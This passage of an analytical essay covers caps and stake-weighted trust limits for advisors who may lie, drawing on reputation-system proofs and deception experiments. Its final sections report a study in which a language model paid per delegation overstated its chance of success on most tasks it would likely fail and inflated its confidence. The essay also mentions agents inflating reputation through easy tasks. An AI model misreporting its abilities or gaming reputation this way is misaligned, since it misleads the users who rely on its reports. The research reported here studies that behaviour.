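The total depends only weakly on the allowance. If the system must withstand 1,000 fake accounts instead of 100, the allowance falls to 0.001. An honest rater then needs 11 correct ratings before she has full influence, and the errors in the meantime add up to 1.96. Each further tenfold increase in the number of accounts adds about 0.83. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information their method discards from an honest rater is at most of the order of log(n/c), however many items she rates.

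Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, also proved that no method can avoid this loss. In the worst case, any (n, c)-robust system must discard information on the order of log(n/c) from each genuine rater. Their proof uses an attacker who knows nothing about the items and rates them at random.

Random ratings are enough for an attacker with many accounts. Suppose the attacker has 1,024 accounts and each one tosses a coin for every film. After one film about 512 accounts have a perfect record, after two about 256, and after ten about one. If the system gave full influence to every account whose first five ratings were correct, about 32 of these accounts would qualify. Each would then reduce the error by 0.25 half the time and increase it by 0.75 the other half, an average increase of 0.25 per film. The system therefore has to keep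 influence low until few lucky accounts remain, which takes about log₂(n/c) films. During that time it can't distinguish an honest expert from a lucky account, so it has to limit her influence too.

So no useful system can withstand an attacker with unlimited fake identities, because it would have to ignore everybody to be safe.

A client with one advisor whose identity he can verify is in a much better position, because n is 1 and he can set c at whatever he is willing to lose to a stranger. The number of identities matters if a dismissed advisor can come back under another name, or if the client tries many advisors in turn and gives each a fresh allowance.

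The Influence Limiter also relies on hearing from the same people repeatedly. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, studied large communities where two people may meet only once and must judge each other through chains of acquaintances. His method limits the damage from each dishonest member, whatever that member does. If users average k interactions each, the damage is at most on the order of ρ × k^(2/3), where ρ is the most anyone can gain or lose in one interaction. No method can reduce it below the order of ρ × k^(1/2), because honest members have to lose about that much before they can tell who is dishonest. Christiano notes that this guarantee is weaker than those available when a decision-maker repeatedly gets feedback on the same source.

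Both bounds are proportional to ρ, so if even one interaction could have a stake of 100, the guarantee is a hundred times weaker than if every stake were 1. This is true even if such interactions are very rare. A cap on individual stakes would restore the stronger guarantee.

### Weighting the account by stakes

The Influence Limiter gives prediction errors about every film equal weight. If a client kept the same kind of account for decisions of unequal importance, an enemy could easily exploit it by earning credit on eight decisions with a stake of 1 and spending it on one with a stake of 100. The account would record harm of 0.75, but the client would have lost 75 more than he would have without her advice.

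*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a scheme for assigning tasks to AI agents. Agents that have earned little trust work under strict constraints, such as caps on the value of a transaction, while agents with a good reputation work with little supervision. It warns that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

The client can prevent this by multiplying each credit and debit by the stake. After eight honest messages on decisions with a stake of 1, the advisor's limit is still 0.874, but it now has to cover the extra loss her advice could cause on a decision with a stake of 100. The client therefore moves his answer on that decision only from 0.5 to 0.509 in response to her advice. If she is an enemy, he loses at most 0.874 more than he would have without her. If she is a friend, he loses 24.1, compared with 25 if he had ignored her and nothing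 if he had followed her advice fully.

The cost is lower if the large decision comes later. Suppose that every hundredth decision has a stake of 100, that the others have a stake of 1, and that the advisor is a friend:

| Peak decision | Her limit just before it | Client's answer if she advises 1 | Client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100th | 23.6 | 0.697 | 9.2 |
| 200th | 64.2 | 0.945 | 0.3 |
| 300th | 113.7 | 1.000 | 0 |

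This loss and the 1.14 that he loses on the first eight decisions add up to about 10.6 over the whole relationship. Under a fixed cap of 10, he would lose 22.5 on every peak decision for as long as he employed her. The best argument for a limit that the advisor can earn her way out of is that the client's losses from being protected come only near the start.

A client who must follow advice completely or not at all would rely on the advisor only if the most extra harm a lie could do, three quarters of the stake, is within her limit. Each true message at the largest permitted stake adds a quarter of that stake to her limit, which raises the next permitted stake by a third. If the permitted stake starts at 1, it reaches 100 after about 16 such decisions.

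A factor of 4/3 also equals 4/(3d) when d is 1, so this is the fastest increase that would not tempt a perfectly patient enemy to wait. A schedule based on 1/d could never rise against her. The stake-weighted account can rise because it grows only when she has helped the client, which an enemy dislikes doing. With the swindler who doesn't mind helping, the client still breaks even, apart from the initial allowance.

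Keeping such an account takes more information than a fixed cap does. The client has to know what he would have decided without the advisor and find out afterwards how much better or worse he did. An investor can compare a recommended fund with the one he would otherwise have bought, but a patient who recovers after following a doctor's advice often can't tell whether he would have recovered anyway.

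### Harm that the account misses

Resnick and Sami measure only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction. They point out that a rating can also mislead the system about later items, and that an attacker can foresee this because most systems use well-known algorithms. Their guarantee doesn't cover this harm, which they leave for future work.

Advice can likewise do harm that outlasts the decision it was about. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* divides the user's loss into a part that depends on the oracle's future influence and a part that comes from the situation the oracle has already steered the user into. A cap on influence bounds only the first part. The paper gives an example with two states, one of them bad and impossible to leave, in which past steering can cause the largest possible loss.

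The client therefore has to include whatever a decision closes off in its stake. If he sells his house on bad advice and can't afford to buy it back, he loses more than the difference in price. If he counts only the price, the advisor can do more harm than she has earned the right to do.

### When the parties choose the stakes themselves

Atakan and colleagues asked how the advisor and client would arrange the stakes if one of them could choose, rather than treating the limit as a rule that the client imposes. They found that if the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes start small and then rise. In their model, however, the client knows what the advisor wants, but the advisor doesn't know whether the client shares her aims. One of their examples is a manufacturer who recommends retail prices to a shop that may have its own reasons for charging something else.

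The correct answer to each decision is 0 or 1, and the advisor wants the client's answer to match it. An unbiased client wants the same, but a biased client wants an answer that is higher by b. If he ever gives such an answer, the advisor knows he is biased and never tells him anything useful again. The total stake of the relationship is fixed, and the advisor or the client decides how to spread it over the periods.

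Consider a biased client with two decisions left. If he does what he prefers on the first, he gets no advice on the last and loses a quarter of its stake. If he does what the advisor wants, he loses b² times the first stake. He is indifferent if the last stake is 4b² times the first. Atakan and colleagues show that the same ratio holds between any two successive stakes in the equilibrium that is best for the advisor, which is also best for the client if his initial reputation is bad enough.

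With a bias b of 1, each stake is four times the previous one. Over four periods, the decisions carry 1.2%, 4.7%, 18.8% and 75.3% of the total. A larger bias makes the stakes rise more steeply, because a more tempted advisor needs a more valuable future to deter him. If b is below one half, the stakes fall over time.

The advisor doesn't try to find out early whether the client is biased, because knowing can increase her expected loss. Suppose b is 1, there are two periods, and the client has a 60% chance of being biased. Her expected loss would be 0.75 of the total stake if she learned his type at the start, compared with 0.56 in the equilibrium. While a biased client is pretending to be unbiased, he does what she wants on the small decision, and she can still usefully advise him. Once she knows he is biased, he does what he wants every time, and she has no reason to tell him the truth.

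One part of this analysis applies directly to a client who is unsure of his advisor. How fast the stakes rise determines whether a person with something to hide acts now or waits, and at the critical speed, that person is indifferent between the two. The 1/d schedule and the formula from Hua and Watson both follow this principle.

Whether the client should stay below that speed depends on what kind of advisor he fears. Steeply rising stakes make an ill-disposed advisor behave well for longer. That may help him if she is an opportunist whose honest work is valuable, like the candidate the board hired, but it can't help him if she is an enemy as patient as he is. Such an enemy gains exactly what he loses, so she will wait only when waiting hurts him more.

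Even with an opportunist, he would have to accept a bad bargain at the end. In the four-period example, the last decision carries three quarters of the total stake, and there is still an even chance that the client is biased when it arrives. If the advisor instead had an even chance of lying at that point, her answer to a yes-or-no question would be worthless to the client.

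## The case against: a careful client needs no cap

If the advisor is a friend, every limit described so far stops the client from using some good advice. A client who reasons correctly can instead protect himself by listening to her on decisions of any size and giving each message only the weight it deserves. A cap then doesn't seem to protect him from anything and only discards information.

### Two decisions and a careful client

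Suppose the two decisions in the earlier game have stakes 1 and x, and four in five advisors are friends. The client still loses the stake times the squared distance between his answer and the truth.

If a message is false with probability q, the client again does best to answer at a distance q from it, and he then loses q(1 − q) on average per unit of stake. This is never more than the quarter he would lose by ignoring the advisor, so a client who knows q can't gain by refusing to listen.

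The value of q depends on when an enemy chooses to lie. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) study a version with twenty decisions, where the fifth has the highest stakes, and prove that it has exactly one equilibrium. With two decisions, a little algebra is enough to find the equilibrium.

Suppose first that every enemy waits until the second decision to lie. The client can then follow the first message completely, and an enemy gains nothing from it. Because friends and enemies both tell the truth at first, he doesn't learn which kind of advisor he has. On the second decision he still thinks there is a 20% chance of a lie, so he places his answer 0.2 away from the message, and an enemy's lie earns her 0.8² × x, or 0.64x. If she had lied at the start, she would have gained 1 immediately and x/4 later, when he ignored her. Waiting is at least as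 good if 0.64x ≥ 1 + 0.25x, or when x is at least about 2.56.

Now suppose that every enemy lies on the first decision. The client allows for this by placing his first answer 0.2 away from the message, so an enemy who lies gains 0.64 on the first decision and x/4 on the second. If she told the truth instead, she would gain only 0.04 on the first, but the client would then be sure she was a friend, and she could gain all of x on the second. She prefers to lie at once if 0.64 + 0.25x ≥ 0.04 + x, that is, if x is at most 0.8.

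When the stake is between 0.8 and 2.56, an enemy sometimes lies on the first decision and sometimes waits. At a stake of 1.5, for example, she lies right away 49% of the time.

When friends and enemies were equally common, some enemies always lied early, however large the second stake was. A 2016 version of Ettinger and Jehiel's paper gives the general rule that the enemies who wait can't outnumber the friends. If four advisors in five are friends, every enemy can wait, and the message is still right 80% of the time.

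A longer run of small decisions makes waiting less attractive to an enemy, because she dislikes giving help. With each extra decision with a stake of 1, she gives up the quarter she would have gained if the client had already stopped listening. With four small decisions before the large one, she is certain to wait only if x is at least 4.5. With ten, x must be at least 8.3.

Now let x be 10, and suppose that the client lets only part of the second decision rest on her word. He answers one half on the remainder, which costs him a quarter of its stake. The table gives his expected losses:

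| Amount resting on advice in the second decision | Chance that an enemy lies on the first | Loss on the first decision | Loss on the advised part of the second | Loss on the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no cap) | 0% | 0 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0% | 0 | 0.48 | 1.75 | 2.23 |
| 1.5 | 49% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 2.13 | 2.39 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| No advice on either decision | – | 0.25 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.75 |

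Without a cap, every enemy waits until the large decision to betray the client. The client loses 0.4 on that decision if the advisor is a friend and 6.4 if she is an enemy, for an average loss of 1.6.

A cap of 3 is above 2.56, so it doesn't change what an enemy does. It only moves 7 units of stake from careful use of her advice, where the client loses 0.16 per unit, to an unaided guess, where he loses 0.25. This raises his loss by 7 × 0.09 = 0.63, to 2.23.

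A cap of 0.8 does change her behaviour. Every enemy now lies on the first decision, where the client loses 0.16 on average. If he catches a lie, which happens one time in five, he ignores her and loses a quarter of the 0.8, an average of 0.04. If the first message is true, he knows she is a friend and loses nothing on the 0.8. But he has to guess on the other 9.2 units, and loses 2.3 on them. Compared with the cap of 3, exposing enemies early reduces his loss by 0.28, but the additional guessing adds 0.55.

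### Why no cap beats careful listening

The same conclusion holds for any stakes, any number of decisions and any share of friends, as long as the dishonest advisors are true enemies. Whatever the client does under a cap, he could also do without one by answering one half on part of a decision. He could do slightly better by giving a single answer to the whole decision. Under the cap of 3, if the message is 1, he answers 0.8 on 3 units and 0.5 on the other 7. If he instead answered with the weighted average, 0.59, on all 10, he would lose 0.19 less whether the message was true or false, because squared error penalizes large misses heavily.

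Removing the cap therefore only gives the client more options. Extra options can hurt a player in many games, because the opponent reacts to them, but they can't in a zero-sum game, where two players have exactly opposed interests. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains that a player in such a game neither gains nor loses by committing to the best plan in advance, provided the plan can include random choices. So the client can't do better by binding himself to a cap than by playing the uncapped game well. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, prove a similar result, that more information can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game.

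The advice game is not quite zero-sum, because the client also cares how he does with a friend. But a friend always tells the truth, so the client's loss with a friend depends only on his own answers. We can therefore add this loss, weighted by the odds of meeting a friend, to the enemy's score without changing any of the enemy's choices. This makes the game zero-sum, so the theorem applies.

The client also doesn't have to predict when an enemy will lie. Suppose he follows the first message fully and, if it proves true, places his second answer 0.2 away from the second message. He loses 1.6 on average if enemies wait until the second decision to lie, and only 1.02 if they lie on the first. He does need to know roughly how many advisors are friends, and he must not trust an advisor more for having told the truth before.

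Careful listening still leaves him far worse off than honest advice would. A client who followed both messages blindly would lose 2.0 on average, and care prevents only a fifth of that loss. *The Confidence Game* finds a comparable limit with a language model as the advisor. The researchers told the model its true probability of success on each task, but it still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that its reports destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation, and that 71% of this loss was unrecoverable for even the most sophisticated user because the reports no longer contained the information.

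### What a record under a cap proves

A client might accept these drawbacks if he could lift the cap once the advisor had proved herself. But her good conduct under the cap may be no evidence of how she would behave without it.

A cap of 4.7 keeps an opportunist with a discount factor of 0.90 honest, so her record is as clean as a friend's. By Bayes' rule, even a thousand true messages therefore leave the odds between the two unchanged. If the client then lifts the cap, the opportunist can gain 100 by lying at the next peak, while giving up a future income worth only 9.

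An enemy's record can be informative if the cap is low enough. In the game with two decisions, a cap of 0.8 makes every enemy lie at once, so a true first message proves that the advisor is a friend. But the client would then want to lift the cap, and an enemy who expects this waits to lie until the stakes are 10, just as she would under a schedule that he might abandon. If the client takes the true message as proof that the advisor is a friend, he follows her advice completely and loses 2.04 on average, more than the 1.6 he would have lost without a cap. If he realizes that she may have been waiting, he discounts her advice by the usual amount and loses the same 1.6.

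Even a small chance that the client will lift the cap, without any promise, can persuade an enemy to delay lying. Suppose he sets the cap at 0.4, which gives an enemy a clear reason to lie immediately, and would trust the advisor completely after a true message. Some enemies will wait to lie if they think there is more than a 1 in 24 chance that he will then lift the cap.

A clean record under a low cap is evidence that an advisor is trustworthy only if she believed the cap was permanent. The client could surprise her by lifting the cap, but the next advisor may hear about this and expect the same. The stake-weighted account avoids the problem because its limit rises only as fast as the advisor's help to the client adds up.

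### Clients who trust too much

The argument against caps assumes that the client weighs advice correctly. A client who blindly follows the advisor's message loses the whole stake if it is false and nothing if it is true. If he ignores her, he loses a quarter of the stake, so following blindly is better only if fewer than a quarter of such messages are false.

If one advisor in five is an enemy, even a blind follower does better without a cap. He loses 2.0 on average, compared with 2.35 under a cap of 3. If three advisors in ten are enemies, he loses 3.0 without a cap, more than the 2.75 he would lose by taking no advice. His best cap is then 4/3, the highest at which an enemy has no reason to wait, and it reduces his loss to 2.57. A careful client would lose 2.1 without any cap, so the cap removes slightly less than half of the extra loss from blind trust.

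Most clients probably fall between blind trust and perfect care. A client who places his answer at a distance d from the message does better than one who ignores the message if the chance of a lie is less than 1/4 + d/2. If he believes that 20% of messages are false and so sets d at 0.2, he still gains by listening as long as the true figure is below 35%. This is a fair margin for error, but it may be too small at a peak decision, where people in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment put too much trust in a clean record.

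### Losses that would ruin the client

Average losses are a poor guide if one large loss would bankrupt the client. Without a cap, the careful client in the example loses 6.4 one time in five. If he can't survive a loss of more than 5, he needs a limit of some kind.

The client could use the advisor's advice for only 6.4 units of the decision and guess on the rest, which would limit his worst loss to 5 and make his average loss 1.92. If he can adjust his answer freely, he does better to use her advice on the whole decision and place his answer 0.29 away from her message instead of 0.2. His worst loss is still 5, but his average loss falls to 1.69.

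The danger of ruin is therefore a good reason for a cap mainly when the client can't moderate his response to the advice. A patient, for example, either has an operation or doesn't. An investor who can only accept or reject a fund can still decide how much money to put into it, so a cap is the natural way for him to avoid being ruined by a lie.

### Advisors who are not enemies

The proof also fails if the advisor's interests are only partly opposed to the client's. Outside zero-sum games, information can hurt the people who receive it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give the example of two players who guess the colour of a card, one after the other. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. If neither has seen the card, the second player picks the colour the first did not, and each expects $3. If both have seen it, both name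 the right colour and each gets only $2.

Commitment can be valuable in such games too. In one of Conitzer's examples, a player has an action that is better for her whatever her opponent does, and she ends up with a payoff of 1 when she plays it. If she can commit to her other action before he moves, he responds in a way that gives her 2. The commitment works only if he sees it and she can't go back on it.

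A cap can do the same for a client whose advisor is an opportunist, if it is low enough that she does better by being honest. Take the earlier case with a discount factor of 0.99, in which she is honest about stakes up to 97 but would lie about a peak of 100. Suppose the client must either follow or ignore her advice on each unit of stake, and does whatever is best for him in each decision. Her advice at a peak can't be reliably honest, because he would then follow it on all 100 units and she would do better to lie. In equilibrium, at least a quarter of her messages at peaks are false, and he loses 25 on average, as much as if she had said nothing. If he binds himself to a cap of 97, she tells the truth and he loses only 0.75, on the 3 units he holds back.

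The client needs a binding rule because, once he expects an honest message, he would want to use it on the last 3 units too. A client who can moderate his answer needs the rule less, because a little doubt about the message already reduces what the advisor can gain by lying.

Limits on early stakes can also help with an opportunist, by making her behave well for longer. Baghirov (2021), in *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction*, studies an official who can hire a firm for a public project that lasts up to three years. A good firm wants what he wants, but a bad one prefers a particular action whatever the facts are. Good firms are so rare that he would not hire any firm for just one year. Over three years, his best strategy is to start with a small part of the project and increase the stakes just fast enough that a bad firm is indifferent between keeping its reputation and using it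 up. In Baghirov's online experiment, people in the official's role earned more under three schedules that started small than under equal stakes.

### When early exposure is worth paying for

A low cap may also expose a dishonest advisor early, which could help the client on many later decisions. This benefit can't justify a cap against a true enemy who values those decisions as much as he does, because the proof covers any number of decisions. Without the cap, she would expose herself at the peak anyway, and he would ignore her from then on. In the equilibrium that Ettinger and Jehiel calculate, the decisions after the peak have no effect on when an enemy lies. However, people in their experiment waited for the peak far less often when the game ended there.

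Early exposure can be worth its cost if friends are rare and the liar is a swindler who doesn't mind helping the client until she strikes. Suppose that every decision has a stake of 10, that both of them have a discount factor of 0.95, and that he must follow her advice or ignore it. He can trust her fully from the start, in which case a swindler lies at once. Or he can begin with a stake of 1 and bind himself to raise it by no more than 5.3% per decision, so that she has no reason to wait and again lies at once. The table shows how much he gains on average, compared with never consulting her:

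| Share of friends | Full trust from the start | Starting at 1 and rising slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4.6 | +0.1 |
| 10% | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| 20% | +4.0 | +2.6 |
| 50% | +21.3 | +7.7 |

If more than about one advisor in six is a friend, the client does better to trust his advisor fully and accept the risk of a large lie, because a slow schedule wastes too much good advice. If friends are rarer than that, full trust soon loses on average, and a small first stake lets him look for a friend at little risk. As in Hua and Watson's model, he can gain something however rare friends are if he starts small enough, though the gain may be tiny. A grant summary on Grantome gives the example of arms-reduction treaties, which countries generally negotiate in phases because a huge, quick agreement would be disastrous for a country that kept its side while the other cheated.

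Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, find a similar threshold in a repeated game where one player decides how far to trust a partner, who can then repay the trust or betray it. In their basic version, the first player gets 24 in each round without trust. Full trust brings 56 if the partner repays it and 0 if not, while low trust brings 32 or 20. They compare this game with one that offers only full trust or none.

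In theory, having the smaller steps available never hurts the first player, because he doesn't have to use them, but it may well hurt his partner. If trustworthy partners are common enough, the first player would trust fully if his only other choice were not to trust at all. When he can take smaller steps, he still prefers to test his partner first. That delays the full benefits of cooperation and can leave the two players with less in total.

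Kartal and colleagues tested this with four pairs of games, varying the payoffs and the share of trustworthy partners. The smaller steps raised combined earnings in only one pair, where the return on trust was fairly low and some partners were computers programmed always to betray. In the other three pairs, most people trusted fully when they had no smaller option, and the smaller steps either made no difference to combined earnings or reduced them.

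## Do advisors wait for the large decision, and do clients see it coming?

The argument that a careful client needs no cap depends on the client being on guard when a lie is most likely. Ettinger and Jehiel tested whether people are, in 23 sessions between 2007 and 2019 with 417 participants, most of them undergraduates at a Paris university. The participants played the game with twenty decisions, usually in a version where the fifth counted five times as much as any other.

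### The set-up

In a baseline session, ten people played clients and eight played advisors. The other two advisors were computer programs that always told the truth, so one advisor in five was a friend. The human advisors were enemies, because they earned the points their clients missed. A client could earn up to 100 points on an ordinary decision and up to 500 on the fifth, and lost points by the same squared-distance rule as in the earlier examples. The players changed partners after twenty decisions, and they played the whole game five times.

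Each human advisor had a quota of 9, 10 or 11 lies and chose when to use them. Ettinger and Jehiel set the quota to study when people lie, rather than whether they mind lying. They told the clients that one advisor in five was a truthful machine and that the others lied about half the time. They did not tell the clients how the human advisors earned their points.

If everyone calculated perfectly, nearly half of the enemies would lie on the first decision, and only 14% would tell the truth four times and then lie on the fifth. A client who had heard only true messages would trust the fourth one almost completely, but on the fifth he would place his answer more than a third of the way from the message.

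### What people did

28% of the enemies waited until the fifth decision to lie, twice the predicted share. They earned an average of 361 points over the first five decisions, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner. In equilibrium, the two groups would have earned the same.

Advisors gained by waiting because clients did not become more cautious. Among clients who had not yet caught a lie, the average distance between answer and message fell slowly from 0.33 on the first decision to 0.285 on the fifth, as if the fifth were no different from the others. After clients caught a lie, the average was 0.475, close to the theoretical recommendation of one half.

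At the peak, clients should have ignored an advisor's clean record. Out of every 100 advisors, 20 were machines and about 22 were people who told the truth four times and then lied. Hardly anyone except the machines got through all five decisions without lying, so about half of the messages that clients heard from advisors with clean records at the peak were false. When an enemy lied, a client at the average distance gave her about 256 points, compared with 125 if he had ignored her. Across friends and enemies, he lost about 23 points by listening at the peak. On the small decisions, clients made the opposite mistake and trusted messages too little.

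These averages combine two kinds of client. Ettinger and Jehiel looked at the 212 cases in which a client had received four true messages in a row. In 57% of them, the client trusted each message at least as much as the one before, including the fifth. In another 24%, his trust held or grew through the fourth message, and then he became more cautious. Over the first five decisions, the trusting clients had an expected score of 615 points and the cautious ones 695. Anyone who answered one half every time would have scored 675, so the trusting clients would have done better by ignoring their advisors.

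### Treating the lying rate as constant

Ettinger and Jehiel explain these results by supposing that about three quarters of people reason coarsely. A coarse client knows that human advisors lie half the time overall, and he assumes that this rate is the same on every decision. He then applies Bayes' rule correctly to the wrong assumption. With one advisor in five a machine, his beliefs develop as follows while the record stays clean:

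| Decision | His belief that the advisor is a machine | Distance of his answer from the message |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% | 0.40 |
| 2nd | 33% | 0.33 |
| 3rd | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4th | 67% | 0.17 |
| 5th | 80% | 0.10 |

By the fifth decision, the client thinks that one message in ten is false. According to the model, the true figure is one in two, because most enemies who are still telling the truth at that point planned to lie when the stakes peak.

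An enemy who understands this client loses little by waiting. Her four true messages earn her 36 points, and her lie at the peak earns 405, for a total of 441. If she lied on the first decision, she would earn 236 over the five decisions. About a quarter of clients see through the plan and answer one half at the peak, which cuts her total against them to 161. Her average across all clients is still 371, so waiting remains the better plan.

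In this account, coarse advisors don't see how a message affects later trust, so they might as well toss a coin each time. By chance, one in 32 of them tells the truth four times and then lies. If a quarter of advisors calculate and the rest toss coins, about 27% tell the truth four times and then lie. Ettinger and Jehiel chose a quarter to match the advisors' behaviour, so the match doesn't test the theory. The clients provide better evidence. The same quarter fits them too, since 24% were cautious, and the cautious clients scored 79 points more than the trusting ones, close to the 80 the theory predicts.

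The prediction is less accurate for enemies who lied early, who earned 292 points instead of the predicted 235. Clients who had caught a lie often tried to guess the right answer instead of answering one half. On an ordinary decision, a wild guess loses 50 points on average, whereas one half loses 25, and the enemy gained the extra 25.

In four of the sessions, the experimenters also paid clients for reporting accurately how likely they thought it was that their advisor was a machine. The trusting clients' confidence rose about as much after a true fifth message as after a true fourth one. The cautious clients' confidence dipped slightly as the peak approached, then jumped when the message at the peak proved true. These cautious clients understood that honesty at a peak is much stronger evidence than honesty on a small matter.

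Ettinger and Jehiel find the same pattern in a story from Robert Cialdini's book on influence. A waiter named Vincent would tell the first customer in a large party that her dish was not at its best that night, and suggest a cheaper one. The party took this as a sign that he was on their side, without asking why a waiter who wanted a large bill might recommend a cheaper dish. Later they accepted his advice on an expensive wine. Ettinger and Jehiel guess that the trick would stop working if too many waiters used it.

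### Larger peaks, fewer friends and better information

In other sessions, the experimenters changed one feature of the game at a time. The points in the table are the enemies' average earnings over the first five decisions.

| Version | Enemies who waited for the peak | Equilibrium prediction | Clients who grew cautious | Points from waiting | Points from lying earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
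| Baseline | 28% | 14% | 24% | 361 | 292 |
| Peak counts ten times | 19% | 18% | 30% | 675 | 403 |
| One friend in ten | 25% | 7.5% | 25% | 355 | 297 |
| Clients know how enemies earn points | 19% | 14% | 17% in the first two games, 31% later | 317 | 290 |
| Game ends after the peak | 5% | 14% | 18% | 353 | 316 |

Fewer enemies waited for the peak when its weight doubled. The change should have led more of them to wait, and at the higher weight waiting earned 272 points more than lying early. The observed share of 19% happens to be close to the predicted 18%, but the 272-point gap could not persist if both sides were calculating correctly. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that a heavier peak attracts more attention from clients, and that some enemies expected this. Part of the fall may also be chance, since human advisors played only about 120 games at the higher weight.

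The quota of lies doesn't seem to be why advisors waited for the peak. The 2016 version of the paper describes four sessions in which human advisors could lie as often as they liked. They lied 46% of the time, and 28% of the advisors again waited for the peak.

When the game ended right after the peak, almost no advisors waited until the peak to lie. They seem to have lied more or less at random. Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that neither the equilibrium nor their theory of coarse reasoning explains this. This is a reason to be cautious about applying their theory to relationships in which the large decision is also known to be the last.

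### How clients learn

Clients became more careful after someone had betrayed them. In the last two games of the baseline sessions, 30% of clients who had met an enemy who waited were cautious at the peak, compared with 3% of those who had not. The gap was wider when clients also knew how the enemies earned their points, at 57% compared with 16%. From the third game on, enemies who waited no longer earned significantly more than those who lied early.

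People can learn to see the betrayal coming, but in this experiment they mostly learned by being betrayed. A student who plays five games in an afternoon loses little by learning this way. A client who faces one peak decision in ten years gets no such practice, and Ettinger and Jehiel point out that newcomers constantly replace experienced people in real markets. Sometimes someone warns the target. Leopold Trepper, the head of the Red Orchestra, pretended to cooperate with the Germans after his arrest and managed to tell Moscow that they controlled the transmitters.

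When lies are frequent and the stakes are constant, clients learn quickly from experience. In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) entered automated sellers in a competition, where they played 20-round games with a mixed pool of AI agents and people. A seller that recommended every item, good or bad, sold 78% of the time in the first round. By the sixth round, this had fallen to 46%, the same as for a seller that recommended only good items.

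Buyers still didn't punish the indiscriminate seller much when an average item was worth its price. In those games it sold 81% of the time over all 20 rounds, compared with 61% for the honest seller. These buyers could learn from false recommendations almost from the start, but an enemy who waits for a peak doesn't give buyers that chance.

Some evidence suggests that people take more care over advice when they have money at stake. In one of the studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often if their answers affected their pay. Those who received the advice anyway answered correctly more often when money was at stake. Such care would help when the stakes peak, but it is different from suspecting that an advisor has been honest in order to prepare for a lie. Ettinger and Jehiel's cautious clients did suspect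 this, according to their stated beliefs.

### How a cap might have changed the results

None of the sessions included a cap, but its effect can be roughly estimated from the model of coarse reasoning. At the peak, a coarse client answers at a distance of 0.1 from a message that is false half the time, so he loses 41 points per unit of stake. He would lose 25 by ignoring the message. On a peak of 5 units, he therefore loses 80 more points by trusting the message than by ignoring it. A cap that let him use the advice on only 2 of the 5 units would save him 48 of those points. Cautious clients would lose nothing under the cap, because they already ignored the message.

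That cap would still not change when the enemies lie. With a quarter of clients cautious, a calculating enemy earns 36 + 67W points by waiting for a peak of weight W, and 111 + 25W by lying on the first decision. She therefore waits unless a cap keeps the peak below about 1.8 times the weight of an ordinary decision.

The closest thing in the data to a test of a cap is the comparison between peaks of weight 10 and weight 5. The share of enemies who waited was higher with the smaller peak (28% against 19%), although the equilibrium predicts that it would be lower. The smaller peak reduced the damage from each betrayal but did not expose enemies any earlier. The comparison is imperfect because a cap leaves the client to settle the rest of the decision on his own, and here the rest disappeared. Both weights are also far above 1.8, so the experiment provides little evidence about a very low cap.

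The cap benefits coarse clients only if friends are rare. If half of the advisors had been machines and 28% of the human ones had still waited for the peak, only about 22% of the messages that followed a clean record at the peak would have been false. That is below the 25% at which even blind trust stops being worthwhile, so the cap would have left coarse clients worse off too.

All the human advisors in this experiment were enemies, so none had income from honest advice to lose. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether a cap keeps an opportunist honest.

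### A language model that is paid when people rely on it

*The Confidence Game* puts a language model in the advisor's role and gives it incentives closer to an opportunist's. The model keeps its fee of 0.10 even if it fails. A completed task is worth 1 to the user, and doing it without help costs 0.50, so the user gains by delegating only if the chance of success is above 60%.

The main experiment used imaginary tasks and gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in 2025. For each task, the researchers privately told the model its chance of success, which was either 85% or 15%, and it chose which of the two figures to report. Any false report was therefore a choice, not an error about its own ability. The researchers instructed it to maximize its fees over two rounds and described it as a strategic agent whose report need not be true.

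The researchers collected about 4,000 first-round reports, varying how honest and how able the user believed the agent to be. The 56% rate of false claims in the previous section comes from these reports. The model almost never understated its chances. Under a differently worded prompt, the rate rose to 86%, so the exact figure depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

They also varied how much the first round counted in the model's total payoff. A false claim always earns the first fee but leads to failure 85% of the time. If the user would stop delegating after a failure, the claim puts the second fee at risk. If the first round has weight w and the second 1 − w, bluffing on every such task raises the model's expected payoff only when w is greater than 0.85 × (1 − w), which means w must be above about 0.46.

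The model's behaviour changed near that point. Its rate of false claims hardly varied at weights of 0.45 or less, but at 0.65 the rate was 12 percentage points higher in cases where one failure would have ended the user's trust. That is roughly how an opportunist should react when the immediate gain grows relative to future income.

But the rate also rose, by 16 points, in cases where the user would have forgiven a failure. The model risked nothing by bluffing in those cases, so it would have earned the most by bluffing every time. It held back because it misjudged the user. It expected to earn less than half of the second fee on average, although that fee was safe, and it put the chance that the user would accept a confident report at 68% when the user was certain to accept. An advisor with these beliefs lies less than one that calculates its payoffs perfectly, but it might lie more once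 it learned how much people trusted it.

The loss from taking the reports at face value also depended on the prompt. It was 68% of the gains from delegation under the main prompt and 85% under the most damaging one. Listening more carefully helps less as the user's trust in the agent rises, and a user who thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent is honest can recover at most 5% of the loss this way.

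The model also exaggerated on real tasks. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions, first outside the game and then as part of it. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 inside it. When it reported confidence of 90% or more, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it.

The fee and the value of a task are the same in both rounds, so this experiment can't show whether a language model would wait for a large decision. Changing the weight of the first round comes closest to testing this, because it makes the present fee matter more to the agent. But it doesn't put more of the user's money at risk, and the model never had to build trust through its own reports before using that trust.

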